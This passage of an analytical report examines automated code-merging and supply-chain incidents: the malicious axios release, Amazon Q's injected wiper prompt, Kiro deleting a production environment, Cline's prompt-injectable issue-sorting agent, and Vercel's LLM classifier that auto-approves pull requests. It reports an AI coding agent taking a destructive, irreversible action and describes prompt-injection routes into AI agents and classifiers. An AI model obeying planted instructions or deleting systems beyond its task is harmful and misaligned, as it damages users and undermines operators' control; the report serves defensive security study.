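The last figure is a minimum because the missing repositories may include more merges by bots. None of these percentages is the chance that a project using Dependabot would merge the malicious version. Calculating it would require knowing how many projects used both Dependabot and axios, including those where the bot had not run during the three hours.

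The 62% is close to the 57% that Mohayeji and colleagues found for security updates in 2019 and 2020, but the two samples are too different to conclude that maintainers treated the malicious update like any other. Mohayeji and colleagues studied genuine security fixes in carefully selected projects, while the 62% covers a single version update in the public repositories that GitGuardian could still see.

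GitGuardian writes that the 50 bot merges happened "without any user interaction". The JHipster workflow shows how this can happen. In the other cases, a person may have approved the update before the bot merged it, as maintainers do at Homebrew.

In the remaining 45 merges, a bot had proposed the update, but the account that merged it was not, as far as GitGuardian's figures show, a bot. Some of these merges may have been made by scripts using a person's token. If people made most of them, then people carried out nearly half of all the merges. GitGuardian observes that developers often approve such pull requests with little scrutiny because they are routine. The company has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger, but its figures suggest that requiring a maintainer to click "merge" would have been weak protection.

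### Why the tests and the version number gave no warning

A maintainer who did look at the pull request would have seen very little, because it typically changes a version number and some lock file entries in the project that uses axios. The malicious change was inside the axios package. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* compares `package.json` in axios 1.14.0 and 1.14.1 and finds one removed script and one added dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, which carried the malware.

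Tests check whether a program still does what its developers expect. If the invoice page at an online shop uses axios to fetch exchange rates, a test can confirm that the rates arrive and that the total is correct. Malware added to axios will not make that test fail if the library still works, and an attacker has good reason to keep it working, since a broken library would attract attention.

The version number was no more informative, because the attacker chose it. Going from 1.14.0 to 1.14.1 is a patch update, which more merge workflows let through than any other kind. The attacker also published 0.30.4, which reached projects still on the older 0.x series.

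Datadog Security Labs found in npm's public records that GitHub Actions had published axios 1.14.0, whereas a user logged in directly had published 1.14.1. A merge workflow could have detected this change and sent the update to a person. Such a check would produce some false alarms, for instance when a maintainer publishes by hand because the automation is broken, but it would provide evidence about where the release came from, which the version number and the project's tests do not.

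Testing an update also carries a risk, because the pipeline has to install the update first, and installing a malicious package can be enough to run its code. Mend (2025) had warned a few months earlier that a malicious update might steal secrets from a build pipeline even if it never reached a developer's machine. Strict review before merging does not prevent this, because the tests usually start as soon as the bot opens the pull request.

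The malware can steal only what the pipeline lets it access. GitGuardian distinguishes two workflow triggers. Under `pull_request`, the code normally gets no secrets and can only read the repository, though in a private repository that still exposes the company's source code. Under `pull_request_target`, it can reach the stored secrets.

On 3 April, JHipster's lead developer forwarded a notice from GitHub to the project's mailing list (Dubois, 2026, *Important Information about your GitHub Account*). GitHub wrote that its investigation of the axios attack had found a GitHub Actions run in one or more repositories associated with his account. He told the team that they would need to replace their tokens. Any credentials the malware had copied would still have worked even if the team had reverted the merge.

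### A cooldown applied to axios

A cooldown acts before tests or review because it delays the pull request itself. Axios 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 and npm removed it at 03:15, so a three-hour cooldown would have delayed any pull request for it until after its removal.

| Cooldown | Earliest proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 00:21 on 31 March | Bots can propose it for 2 hours 54 minutes |
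| 1 hour | 01:21 on 31 March | Bots can still propose it for 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 3 hours | 03:21 on 31 March | npm removes it 6 minutes earlier |
| 1 day | 00:21 on 1 April | npm removes it about 21 hours earlier |
| 3 days | 00:21 on 3 April | npm removes it about 69 hours earlier |

At JHipster, a one-hour cooldown would have delayed the bot's proposal of the malicious version by at least 20 minutes and might have changed nothing else. A three-day cooldown would have prevented the proposal even if npm had taken 20 times as long to respond.

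By March 2026, both bots could already apply a cooldown, a minimum wait before proposing an update to a newly released version. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) announced it as an option in July 2025, mainly for teams that wanted fewer or more conservative updates. In November 2025, Mend added a three-day cooldown to Renovate for npm packages, but only for users of its "best practices" configuration. Projects using Dependabot's default settings had no cooldown when the attack happened.

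Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before opening a version update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Users can choose another period or switch the cooldown off.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports the three-day period with a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, and argues that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. In one of these attacks, in September 2025, malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and other popular packages stayed up for about two hours. The review is good evidence about attacks that people discover quickly, but weaker evidence about how many malicious releases survive for longer than three days, because it cannot include undiscovered attacks. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against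 a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

Cooldowns may still help when every project uses them, because automated scanners and security researchers can examine a release without adopting it in a real product. GitHub expects them to do this during the wait, and in the axios case outsiders raised the alarm within about 40 minutes. This partly eases the common worry that if every project waited three days, malware might be discovered three days later. But some attacks may only become visible when real projects install the release, and a universal cooldown would postpone the discovery of those attacks as well as the damage.

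A cooldown on the bot also does not cover upgrades made in other ways. In GitGuardian's sample, 60 of the 214 pull requests did not come from bots, and 313 upgrades went directly to a branch. Datadog Security Labs notes that anyone who installed axios without specifying a version during the attack received 1.14.1, because npm listed it as the latest. GitGuardian therefore recommends setting a minimum release age in the package manager too, which npm supports from version 11.10.0. It advises doing so for every package manager on a machine, including unused ones, because an AI coding agent may pick a different tool from the one the team has configured. GitGuardian helped investigate a case from an attack on another package, LiteLLM, in which a coding agent had updated a lock file on its own initiative and thereby installed the malware. The project was an experiment outside the company's monitoring,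 and an unusual load on the system revealed the infection.

### Security fixes and the gaps in a cooldown

Waiting is risky when the new release fixes a vulnerability that attackers already know about. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project that had set a 24-hour minimum release age in pnpm, a package manager. When a serious vulnerability came to light in a major library, the setting blocked the fixed version, so the team exempted that package.

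In older data, Mohayeji and colleagues found that developers who did not merge a security update usually fixed the vulnerability by hand, but that this often took up to several months. Three days is short by comparison, but it may be far too long for a vulnerability under active attack.

Dependabot and Renovate deal with this by exempting security updates. Dependabot opens them immediately, and Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* states that they bypass its waiting period. This resolves most of the conflict if the bot can identify a release as a security fix. Dependabot relies on the Advisory Database for this, so if a maintainer publishes a fix before its advisory exists, the cooldown applies as it would to any other release.

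The exemption also gives the most urgent updates the least time for outside scrutiny. If a merge workflow approves everything from Dependabot, as lethain's does, a new release that counts as a security fix can reach the main branch on the day it appears. A team could reasonably accept this for patches to known vulnerabilities, or have a person review security updates and leave older version updates to the bot. The workflows at JHipster and on lethain's blog check the author and the size of the version step, but not whether the update is a security fix.

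A cooldown's effectiveness depends on how the tool measures a release's age. According to Renovate's documentation, versions before 42 treated a release without a publication time as old enough, so the cooldown did nothing for registries that did not supply one. Renovate now holds such releases back by default. It also takes the time from the registry where it can, because a publisher who controlled the timestamp could make a new release look old.

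A workflow can refer to an action by a label such as `v7`, which the action's owner can move to different code, or by a digest, which identifies one exact commit. Security guides recommend pinning the digest so that the code cannot change unexpectedly. But Renovate can update the digest when the label moves, and this left another gap. According to VulnCheck's *Renovate before 44.3.1 Authentication Bypass via Digest Updates*, versions before 44.3.1 opened pull requests for these updates before the minimum age had passed. Renovate marked the age check as pending, but the project's workflows could already run the new code.

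GitGuardian observed updates of this kind during another attack in March 2026, on `trivy-action`, a component that scans software for vulnerabilities. In a few repositories, Renovate replaced the pinned digest with that of a malicious commit, although the version had not changed. The change to the workflow file then triggered the workflow. These projects had pinned the action as advised but had also given a bot permission to update the pin.

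Renovate has since closed the gap in its own check, but the age of a digest is still somewhat uncertain. If someone moves an existing label to new code, some sources still give the original release date, and Renovate may immediately treat the new code as old enough.

Renovate's waiting period also depends on the package manager for transitive dependencies, such as the `plain-crypto-js` package that reached users through axios. Renovate gives npm a cut-off date so that it ignores anything newer. If the existing lock file contains a package published after that date, npm stops with an error, and Renovate retries without the cut-off and logs a warning. This keeps updates working for projects that have just introduced a cooldown, but until Renovate next rebuilds the lock file from scratch, a new transitive dependency can enter without the configured wait.

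## Amazon Q, Kiro and Cline: automation with more access than its task needed

The dependency bots that proposed the malicious axios release were doing their assigned job. In three other incidents between July 2025 and February 2026, the problem was that automation had access it did not need. A build service at Amazon could write to the repository whose code it was testing. An AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, worked with an engineer's permissions. An agent that sorted bug reports for Cline, a coding assistant, shared storage with the process that published Cline's releases. None of these tasks involved merging code, so a company that checked only the permissions of its merge agents would have missed all three problems.

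### Amazon Q Developer: a build token that could change the code

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant. Its extension for Visual Studio Code had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). AWS develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where outsiders can propose changes.

The repository used AWS CodeBuild, a service that compiles code, runs tests and produces packages. CodeBuild has to read the repository and needs some extra rights so that GitHub can notify it of new changes, but it does not need to edit the code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the extension's CodeBuild configuration contained an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token". An attacker obtained the token and used it to commit malicious code, which AWS's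 release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explained that builds run the code contributors submit, and that this code can reach anything in the build environment, which in this case included the token. AWS said the weakness allows unapproved changes where a repository lacks sufficient controls and its credentials are too broad. A read-only token could not have been used to change the extension. A rule requiring a person to approve every change to the main branch, with no exemption for the token, would also have been an obstacle. AWS has not said whether the branch had such a rule.

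The attacker claimed that a simple pull request had been enough to get in, according to the first public report, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. SC Media quotes the attacker as having received "admin credentials on a silver platter". A pull request can start a build, so the claim broadly fits AWS's explanation. But the attacker apparently dated the pull request to late June, and Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* found no activity in the repository that month by the account that later committed the code. The attacker may have used another account.

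The added code contained instructions for the AI assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS said a syntax error prevented it from executing. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that some researchers believed the code had run but done no harm. Either way, no control at AWS had kept the code out of the release, and users escaped damage because of how the attacker had written it.

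Zenity Labs worked out most of the dates below from public GitHub records. The last one comes from AWS's bulletin, converted from Pacific time.

| July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker's code is on the main branch |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0, which contains it |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request removes the code |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 without it |
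| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its report |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its security bulletin |

The code therefore stayed on the main branch for about five days, and for the last 27 hours it was also in a published release. TechRadar instead reports that suspicious activity came to light on 23 July and the clean version followed a day later. The GitHub records make this unlikely, and Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* also puts the removal on 18 July. The later dates are probably when the public found out.

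Neither AWS's tests nor its release process seems to have detected the attack. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the weakness in CodeBuild, and while investigating their report AWS discovered that someone had already exploited it. The attacker had taken tokens for two repositories, one for the extension and one for a software kit for the .NET platform. AWS has not said when it received the report. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the attacker had tried to exploit "a known issue", but did not say how long AWS had known about it.

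Users learned of the problem almost five days after AWS replaced the release. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticised the delay, which AWS's spokespeople had not explained on the record. An earlier notice would have let people who still had version 1.84.0 check their computers.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and, according to Tom's Hardware, changed its guidelines for managing contributions. It also made the token harder for code in a CodeBuild build to access. AWS advised customers not to automatically build pull requests from people they do not trust, and to revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary".

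In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described another weakness in how AWS had set up builds for its own public repositories. A filter meant to limit builds to trusted contributors was too loose, and one automation account it protected had full administrative rights, including the ability to approve pull requests. AWS (2026) replaced credentials, checked all its other open-source repositories for the same misconfiguration and found no sign in its logs that an attacker had exploited the weakness. Checking the filters does not show whether the account that runs a build needs administrative rights.

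### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's permissions

Kiro is an AI coding tool from AWS that can make changes as well as suggest them. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, broke down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The press reports behind the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gave no exact day. Kiro had been working on a running system rather than a pull request, but the incident raises the same question of who had to approve the change.

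The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account, and Amazon published a reply. The two compare as follows, with some of Amazon's points coming from statements that The Decoder quotes:

| | Financial Times account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
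| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, in the form of a misconfigured role |
| Permissions | AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval by the operator | Engineers let the agent work "without intervention" | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
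| Approval by a second person | Normally required, but not for these changes | AWS added mandatory peer review for production access afterwards |
| Extent | An interruption of 13 hours | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |

The two accounts differ in tone, but in both, an engineer's access was broad enough to let a destructive change through. In its published reply, Amazon blames the engineer's access role and does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment.

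The two accounts imply different things about the missing approval. If the Financial Times is right, AWS already expected a second person to approve changes of this kind, but the rule wasn't applied to the agent's work because it counted as the engineer's own. The remedy would be to apply the existing rule to agents. If the main fault was the role's configuration, as Amazon argues, a correct configuration should have blocked the deletion before anyone had to consider approving it. But Amazon also made peer review mandatory, which suggests that review had been optional for at least some production access, and that Amazon did not want to rely on correctly configured roles alone.

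Kiro's default request for authorisation is a separate safeguard. It goes to the person using the tool, whose permissions Kiro was also using in this case. Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved the deletion or an earlier setting allowed Kiro to proceed without asking. A confirmation prompt gives the operator a chance to catch a mistake, but it does not provide separation of duties.

Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A person with the same role did have permission to delete the environment, but may have been less likely to do it. An engineer who knows that customers depend on a system has reason to look for a less drastic repair first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this does not mean it had compared how often mistakes happen with and without them.

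No published account gives the time between the deletion and its discovery, or identifies who noticed it. The interruption lasted thirteen hours, but AWS's staff may have known about it almost from the start. The role's excess permissions could have existed for months without causing any visible problem, and Amazon has not said when the role acquired them.

AWS's new safeguards included staff training and peer review. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counted as a "peer" or whether the requirement covered production access for an agent. If a colleague only approves an engineer's access once, nobody else sees the individual changes the agent then makes with it, whereas approving each risky change would give the colleague a chance to object to a deletion. Reports of a senior sign-off rule followed a different set of outages in March, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not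 introduced new approval requirements for engineers.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon. The December outage is the only one that both the newspaper and Amazon confirm.

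### Cline: an issue-sorting agent next to the release process

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that users can install as a code editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, the registry that also distributed axios. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of how an unauthorised version of the command-line program reached npm on 17 February 2026.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a GitHub Actions workflow that used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort new issues (the bug reports and requests that users file on GitHub). Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. Claude could run almost any shell command on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job.

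The workflow's listed permissions appeared to suit its task. It could read the repository and write to issues but not push code, so someone who checked only that list would have found little to object to.

But the sorting agent's workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline. A cache stores files from earlier runs so that later runs do not have to download or build them again, and GitHub makes it available to the workflows in a repository even if they do not explicitly use it. An outsider who got Claude to follow instructions in an issue could therefore tamper with files that the release workflow relied on and reach credentials that the sorting agent did not have.

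The setup had no reliable way to keep a stranger's text from turning into commands, and it did not separate the files of a workflow open to strangers from those of the release workflow. Rizwan writes that giving a language model shell access while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, 11 days after the workflow went live. Cline did nothing about the report for 39 days, until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, so the repair was evidently easy. Rizwan does not explain the delay, but Cline has since begun setting up a formal process with response deadlines and active monitoring of its security mailbox, which suggests that nobody had clear responsibility for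 such reports.

Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials on 9 February. It replaced those for the two marketplaces that distribute its Visual Studio Code extension, but for npm the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens because it did not show the exposed one, so the replacement seemed to have worked. Trying the old token would have been a better test, because npm would still have accepted it.

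Eight days later, at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. By 11:23 am, Cline had published a clean version, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the token. The unauthorised version had been available for about eight hours, compared with three for the malicious axios release. Rizwan does not say who noticed the unauthorised version. A public advisory followed on 19 February, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026).

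Cline considers the effect on users low, and the facts it reports support this. But the outcome depended on what the attacker chose to publish, and the same token could have published a version that stole passwords.

The release never passed through a pull request, so no review threshold or required check could have stopped it. Cline's source code was unaffected. The company traced every commit to the main branch between 21 December and 17 February to a team member or a reviewed contribution. It also compared the npm packages for all releases from that period with the source code, file by file, and found no other unauthorised releases.

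Cline removed the AI workflows that sorted issues, and any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. GitHub Actions now authenticates to npm separately for each release, so there is no stored token that someone could forget to delete. When Cline replaces a credential, it must now test the credential itself instead of relying on a management page.

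Each new release also carries a cryptographic record of the commit and workflow run that produced it. This would make a package published with a stolen token easier to recognise, as npm's public records did for axios. It would give less protection if an attacker tampered with the release workflow, because the record would still correctly list Cline's own workflow and a genuine commit. Keeping the cache away from that workflow guards against such tampering more directly.

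### Three routes to excess access

*A token granted too broadly* is the easiest problem to find, because somebody can list the token's permissions and compare them with the task. At Amazon Q, the comparison would have shown a build service that could commit code. Such tokens survive partly because setting up an integration often takes more permissions than running it. CodeBuild, for instance, needs permission to create the notifications that start its builds. A team can withdraw these permissions after setup, but the builds work just as well if nobody does.

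An agent that works with *permissions inherited from a person* has no permission list of its own to check. Even a careful audit of the engineer's role may find nothing wrong, since some engineers need to be able to delete an environment. The permission becomes excessive when the engineer gives an agent a smaller task that doesn't need it. On GitHub, an agent that uses a person's login also inherits that person's right to approve pull requests. Giving the agent its own identity, such as a GitHub App, avoids this.

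An agent that shares an environment with a more privileged process can gain access that its own credentials do not give it. Cline could have narrowed the sorting agent's token further and still left the route to the release workflow open. To find this kind of excess access, a reviewer has to check which files, caches and machines the agent can affect, and which other processes rely on them. The answer can change when a colleague adds a release workflow to the same repository, even if nobody changes the agent.

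Amazon Q's token had broader permissions than it needed, and code from outsiders could access it. A read-only token or a build environment without the token would have prevented the attacker from using it to change the extension. At Cline, the sorting agent already had read-only access to the code, so protection required separating the agent from the release workflow or removing its shell access.

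## Vercel, 2026: a language model decides which changes need a human

Homebrew's bot and the dependency workflows used fixed conditions to decide which changes could skip human review. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, uses a language model for much of that decision. The model labels each change to one of the company's largest repositories as HIGH or LOW risk, and a merge agent approves the LOW ones without requiring human review. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe the design and the results of a trial in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

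### The queue before the trial

The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. It received more than 400 pull requests a week, and each needed a person's approval. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Reviewers approved over half of them without writing a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

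Phamous and colleagues distinguish between review to agree on what to build and how, which they call alignment, and review to verify that the result works. They argue that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification, and that AI can do this well. Under the old rule, a documentation fix waited in the same queue as a change to the login code, and coding agents were making the queue longer.

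### How the model labels a change

Vercel sends the diff, title and description of each pull request to Gemini, Google's language model, which labels it HIGH or LOW. HIGH covers changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers visual changes, tests, documentation, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and new features that are still switched off.

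The model must first quote lines from the diff, then give its reasoning and a list of the changes, and state the label last. A language model's earlier output influences what it writes next, so if the label came first, the quotes might only justify it. In Vercel's published example, the model quotes a line that sets a colour, writes that only the dashboard's theme changes, and labels the change LOW.

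Vercel tuned the classifier to err on the side of HIGH, because an unnecessary review does less harm than letting risky code through. However, the label defaults to LOW when the model finds no evidence of risk in the code, and some dangerous changes contain little such evidence. Vercel's *Agent responsibly*, based on an internal talk and published a week earlier, mentions a database query that passes its tests but scans every row in production, and a cache that keeps growing until it brings down the database that holds it. Whether such code is dangerous depends on the traffic and the amount of data, which the diff does not show.

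Three fixed rules apply whatever the model answers:

- A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always HIGH.
- Changes to files with designated code owners always need human review.
- The agent never approves a pull request from an untrusted author, such as a first-time contributor or a placeholder account.

The code-owner rule gives the firmest protection because it does not depend on the model's judgement, but it covers only listed files. The author rule keeps outsiders from getting automatic approval but does not stop a trusted employee from submitting code that an AI agent wrote. Phamous and colleagues describe no separate rule for such changes.

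A comparable system at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, is stricter on this point. North (2026) explains in *Review is the bottleneck now* that a person must merge any pull request written by an agent or bot, and becomes accountable for the merge. Rewind also gives its models a smaller role in the decision. A dozen or more specialised AI reviewers report problems, and ordinary code with its own tests turns their findings into a verdict.

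Vercel pays about 5.4 cents per assessment and $51 a week in total, or roughly 940 assessments for a little over 400 pull requests. The classifier therefore probably runs again when someone pushes new commits. Otherwise, a developer could get a LOW label for a harmless first version and then add riskier code. Phamous and colleagues do not say whether a new push also cancels an approval the agent has already given.

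### No tools and two possible outcomes

Whoever opens a pull request controls the text that the model reads and could hide instructions in it. At Cline, an AI agent that processed strangers' text could run shell commands. Vercel's classifier has no tools, so it cannot run code, open files or call other services. A surrounding program approves the pull request if the model labels it LOW and posts a warning if the label is HIGH. An attacker who fully controlled the model's answer could still only choose between these two outcomes.

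If the model does not respond, or its answer is invalid, the pull request goes to ordinary human review. Vercel calls this "fail-open", although security engineers normally use that term for a control that lets everything through when it breaks. Vercel's system does the opposite, so an outage only slows merging. The fallback catches only missing or invalid answers, so if the model rates a dangerous change LOW, the agent approves it.

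Vercel strips invisible characters from the input, because GitHub preserves them in diffs and attackers have used them to hide instructions. It also runs three simulated attacks every time it deploys the classifier, which has to withstand all of them. Phamous and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are no guarantee. They cite research in which such attacks bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates between 71% and 100%.

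Vercel puts the worst outcome of a successful attack at "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". This understates the danger, since an attacker would aim to make the model classify a high-risk change as LOW. The fixed rules are mainly what limit the attacker, who would need a trusted account, or control over a coding agent whose work a trusted developer submits, and would have to stay below 100 files and avoid the code owners' files. Within those limits, the attacker could also try to get more than one change through.

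### Three phases and the rules for stopping

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled every pull request, but the label was an informational check that did not affect merging. Vercel compared the labels with its own assessments and revised the prompt for about three weeks. In the second phase, the agent posted the label and its reasons on each pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. Staff added misclassified pull requests to the classifier's test cases. In the third phase, the agent started approving LOW changes, and its approval satisfied the branch protection rule. HIGH changes still needed human review, and authors could ask for a review of any change.

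Before the test, Vercel set three conditions that would end it:

- The revert rate rises above 5.1%, three times the baseline of 1.7%.
- Rollbacks, in which staff return the live site to an earlier version, exceed 7.2 a week, also meant as three times the baseline.
- The team's attitude turns negative.

Fixing the conditions in advance made it harder to explain away a bad result. But the limit on reverts was very generous. At 5.1%, it allowed 34 reverts among the 671 changes that eventually skipped review. At the rate Vercel measured for low-risk changes that people did review, there would have been two or three. The revert rate for unreviewed changes could therefore have been more than ten times higher without ending the trial, and higher still if Vercel calculated the rate across the whole repository. Phamous and colleagues also mention a much stricter safety threshold of 1%, but they do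 not list it among the conditions for stopping.

### What changed

Of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, developers reverted none. They reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. No rollback resulted from an automatically approved change. Phamous and colleagues also report these changes in speed and workload:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
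| Pull requests per active author per week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review of large HIGH changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| HIGH changes that reviewers rubber-stamped | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Security concerns raised in review | 6.3% | 27.2% |
| Rollbacks per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The 58% in the title is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Phamous and colleagues present it as the share of all pull requests that merge without a human reviewer. But the 671 unreviewed changes are 57% of the 1,184 changes labelled LOW, and HIGH changes can never skip review. Even if every pull request were labelled LOW, only 57% would merge without review at that rate. Either the 58% is a share of the LOW changes, or it comes from a later period in which fewer authors asked for a review.

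The shorter wait for large, risky changes is a benefit if it lasts, and it supports the argument that reviewers had been spending their time on the wrong changes. The rise in security concerns is harder to interpret. It comes from 261 HIGH changes in what Phamous and colleagues call "stage 2". If that means the second phase, people still had to review every pull request, and the visible labels would explain the improvement better than a lighter workload would. A team could then get this benefit without letting any change skip review. The share of rubber-stamped HIGH changes hardly moved.

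The busiest period for merging also shifted from 2–4 pm to 6–10 pm Pacific time, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Phamous and colleagues count this as a gain because engineers no longer wait for a colleague to come online. It also means more changes are merged when fewer colleagues are around to notice a fault.

One rollback during the trial followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled the change HIGH, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it. The label was right, but the review it triggered did not prevent the incident. A single case cannot show how often reviewers miss such problems.

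### What 0 out of 671 can show

Zero reverts in 671 changes does not mean that the true revert rate is zero. Phamous and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.6%, taken from a 95% confidence interval of a type named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. The interval contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. For *n* changes, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Since the observed rate is zero, the condition is:

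*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides, dividing by *p* and solving for *p* gives:

*p* ≤ 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

With *n* = 671, the limit is 3.84 / 674.84, or 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.57%, each change would have a 99.43% chance of surviving, and the chance that all 671 survived would be 0.9943⁶⁷¹, or about 2%. Higher rates would make that result less likely.

The calculation supports only the claim that changes like these, merged under these conditions, have a revert rate below about 0.6%. The data are too sparse to show that reviewed and unreviewed changes have "the same revert rate", as Phamous and colleagues put it. The reviewed group had two reverts out of 513, or 0.39%, and the same method gives a range from 0.1% to 1.4%. Even if review made no difference, both reverts would fall in that group about 19% of the time. Unreviewed changes could be slightly safer, equally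 safe or slightly more dangerous.

They are even weaker evidence about rare, severe errors. If one low-risk change in 2,000 exposed customers' data, there would still be about a 71% chance of seeing no such error in 671 changes. At 200 unreviewed merges a week, somewhat fewer than the 58% implies, such an error would occur every ten weeks on average. To lower the upper limit to one in 2,000, Vercel would need about 7,700 merges in a row without one, which would take about nine months.

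The formula also treats the changes as independent and equally risky. That assumption may be tolerable for everyday mistakes, but it does not hold for an attacker, who would keep looking for the type of change that the model gets wrong.

### Authors chose whether to have a review

Vercel did not assign changes to the reviewed and unreviewed groups at random, although Phamous and colleagues call the 513 reviewed changes a control group. Authors could ask for a review, and some teams preferred to keep reviewing. Authors have more reason to ask for a review when they are unsure about a change, so the reviewed group may have contained the harder changes. If so, the unreviewed changes would have had fewer reverts even if review prevented some reverts. The same problem affects the comparison of merge times, where the median was half an hour for unreviewed changes and 2.3 hours for reviewed ones.

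Developers' choice to request a review also acted as a second filter behind the model. If a manager discourages voluntary reviews, or coding agents submit changes without anyone who can recognize when a change is doubtful, the revert rate could rise even if the classifier doesn't change.

Vercel could have separated these effects by requiring review for a randomly chosen half of the LOW changes. It could also have compared LOW changes from the third phase with those from the first two, when the model was already labelling changes but people still had to review them. Phamous and colleagues give only the overall baseline of 1.7%, which includes risky changes.

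Reverts are a limited measure. A developer may fix a bug with a new pull request instead of reverting the original, and a slow memory leak or a missing access check may go unnoticed for months. The trial's 1,184 low-risk changes probably cover a few weeks of work in this repository, so the most recent ones had little time to show a fault. In a later guide to evaluating coding agents, Vercel calls merge and revert rates "short-horizon proxies" that miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. Vercel makes this criticism about a study of another company and does not mention its own 671 changes in the guide.

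### Sensitive changes with a LOW label

The classifier labelled 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes LOW, although Vercel's own definition puts both categories under HIGH. The promise that HIGH changes "always require human review" therefore does not cover them.

The error rates on harmless changes were far lower, with the model labelling 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes HIGH. Some difference is natural, since a colour is easier to recognise than a security problem. But it is somewhat surprising because Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards HIGH. With so few false alarms in the easy categories, Vercel may have had room to make the classifier more cautious, though this might have produced more false alarms on other types of change.

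Phamous and colleagues do not say how many security changes the repository receives or who classified them as security changes, so it is unclear how much the errors matter. Some of the 8% may have been trivial, such as a reworded comment in a security file, and code-owner rules may have sent others to a person anyway. If neither was true and the repository received ten security changes a week, about 40 a year would qualify for automatic approval. Vercel could check by having someone read every security change that the model labelled LOW, which would take little time and reveal more than the revert rate.

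### Whether mandatory review was "theater"

Phamous and colleagues conclude that "mandatory review was already theater", because 52% of reviews "produced nothing", meaning that the reviewer approved without commenting. But a reviewer who reads a correct change carefully has no reason to comment, and even five minutes is ample time to review a one-line styling change.

The trial's figures suggest that silent approvals have some value to the people who give them. After review became voluntary, 43% of low-risk changes still received a review, and 70% of those reviews contained no comment. Some people may have reviewed out of habit, but Phamous and colleagues mention collaboration and sharing knowledge as reasons.

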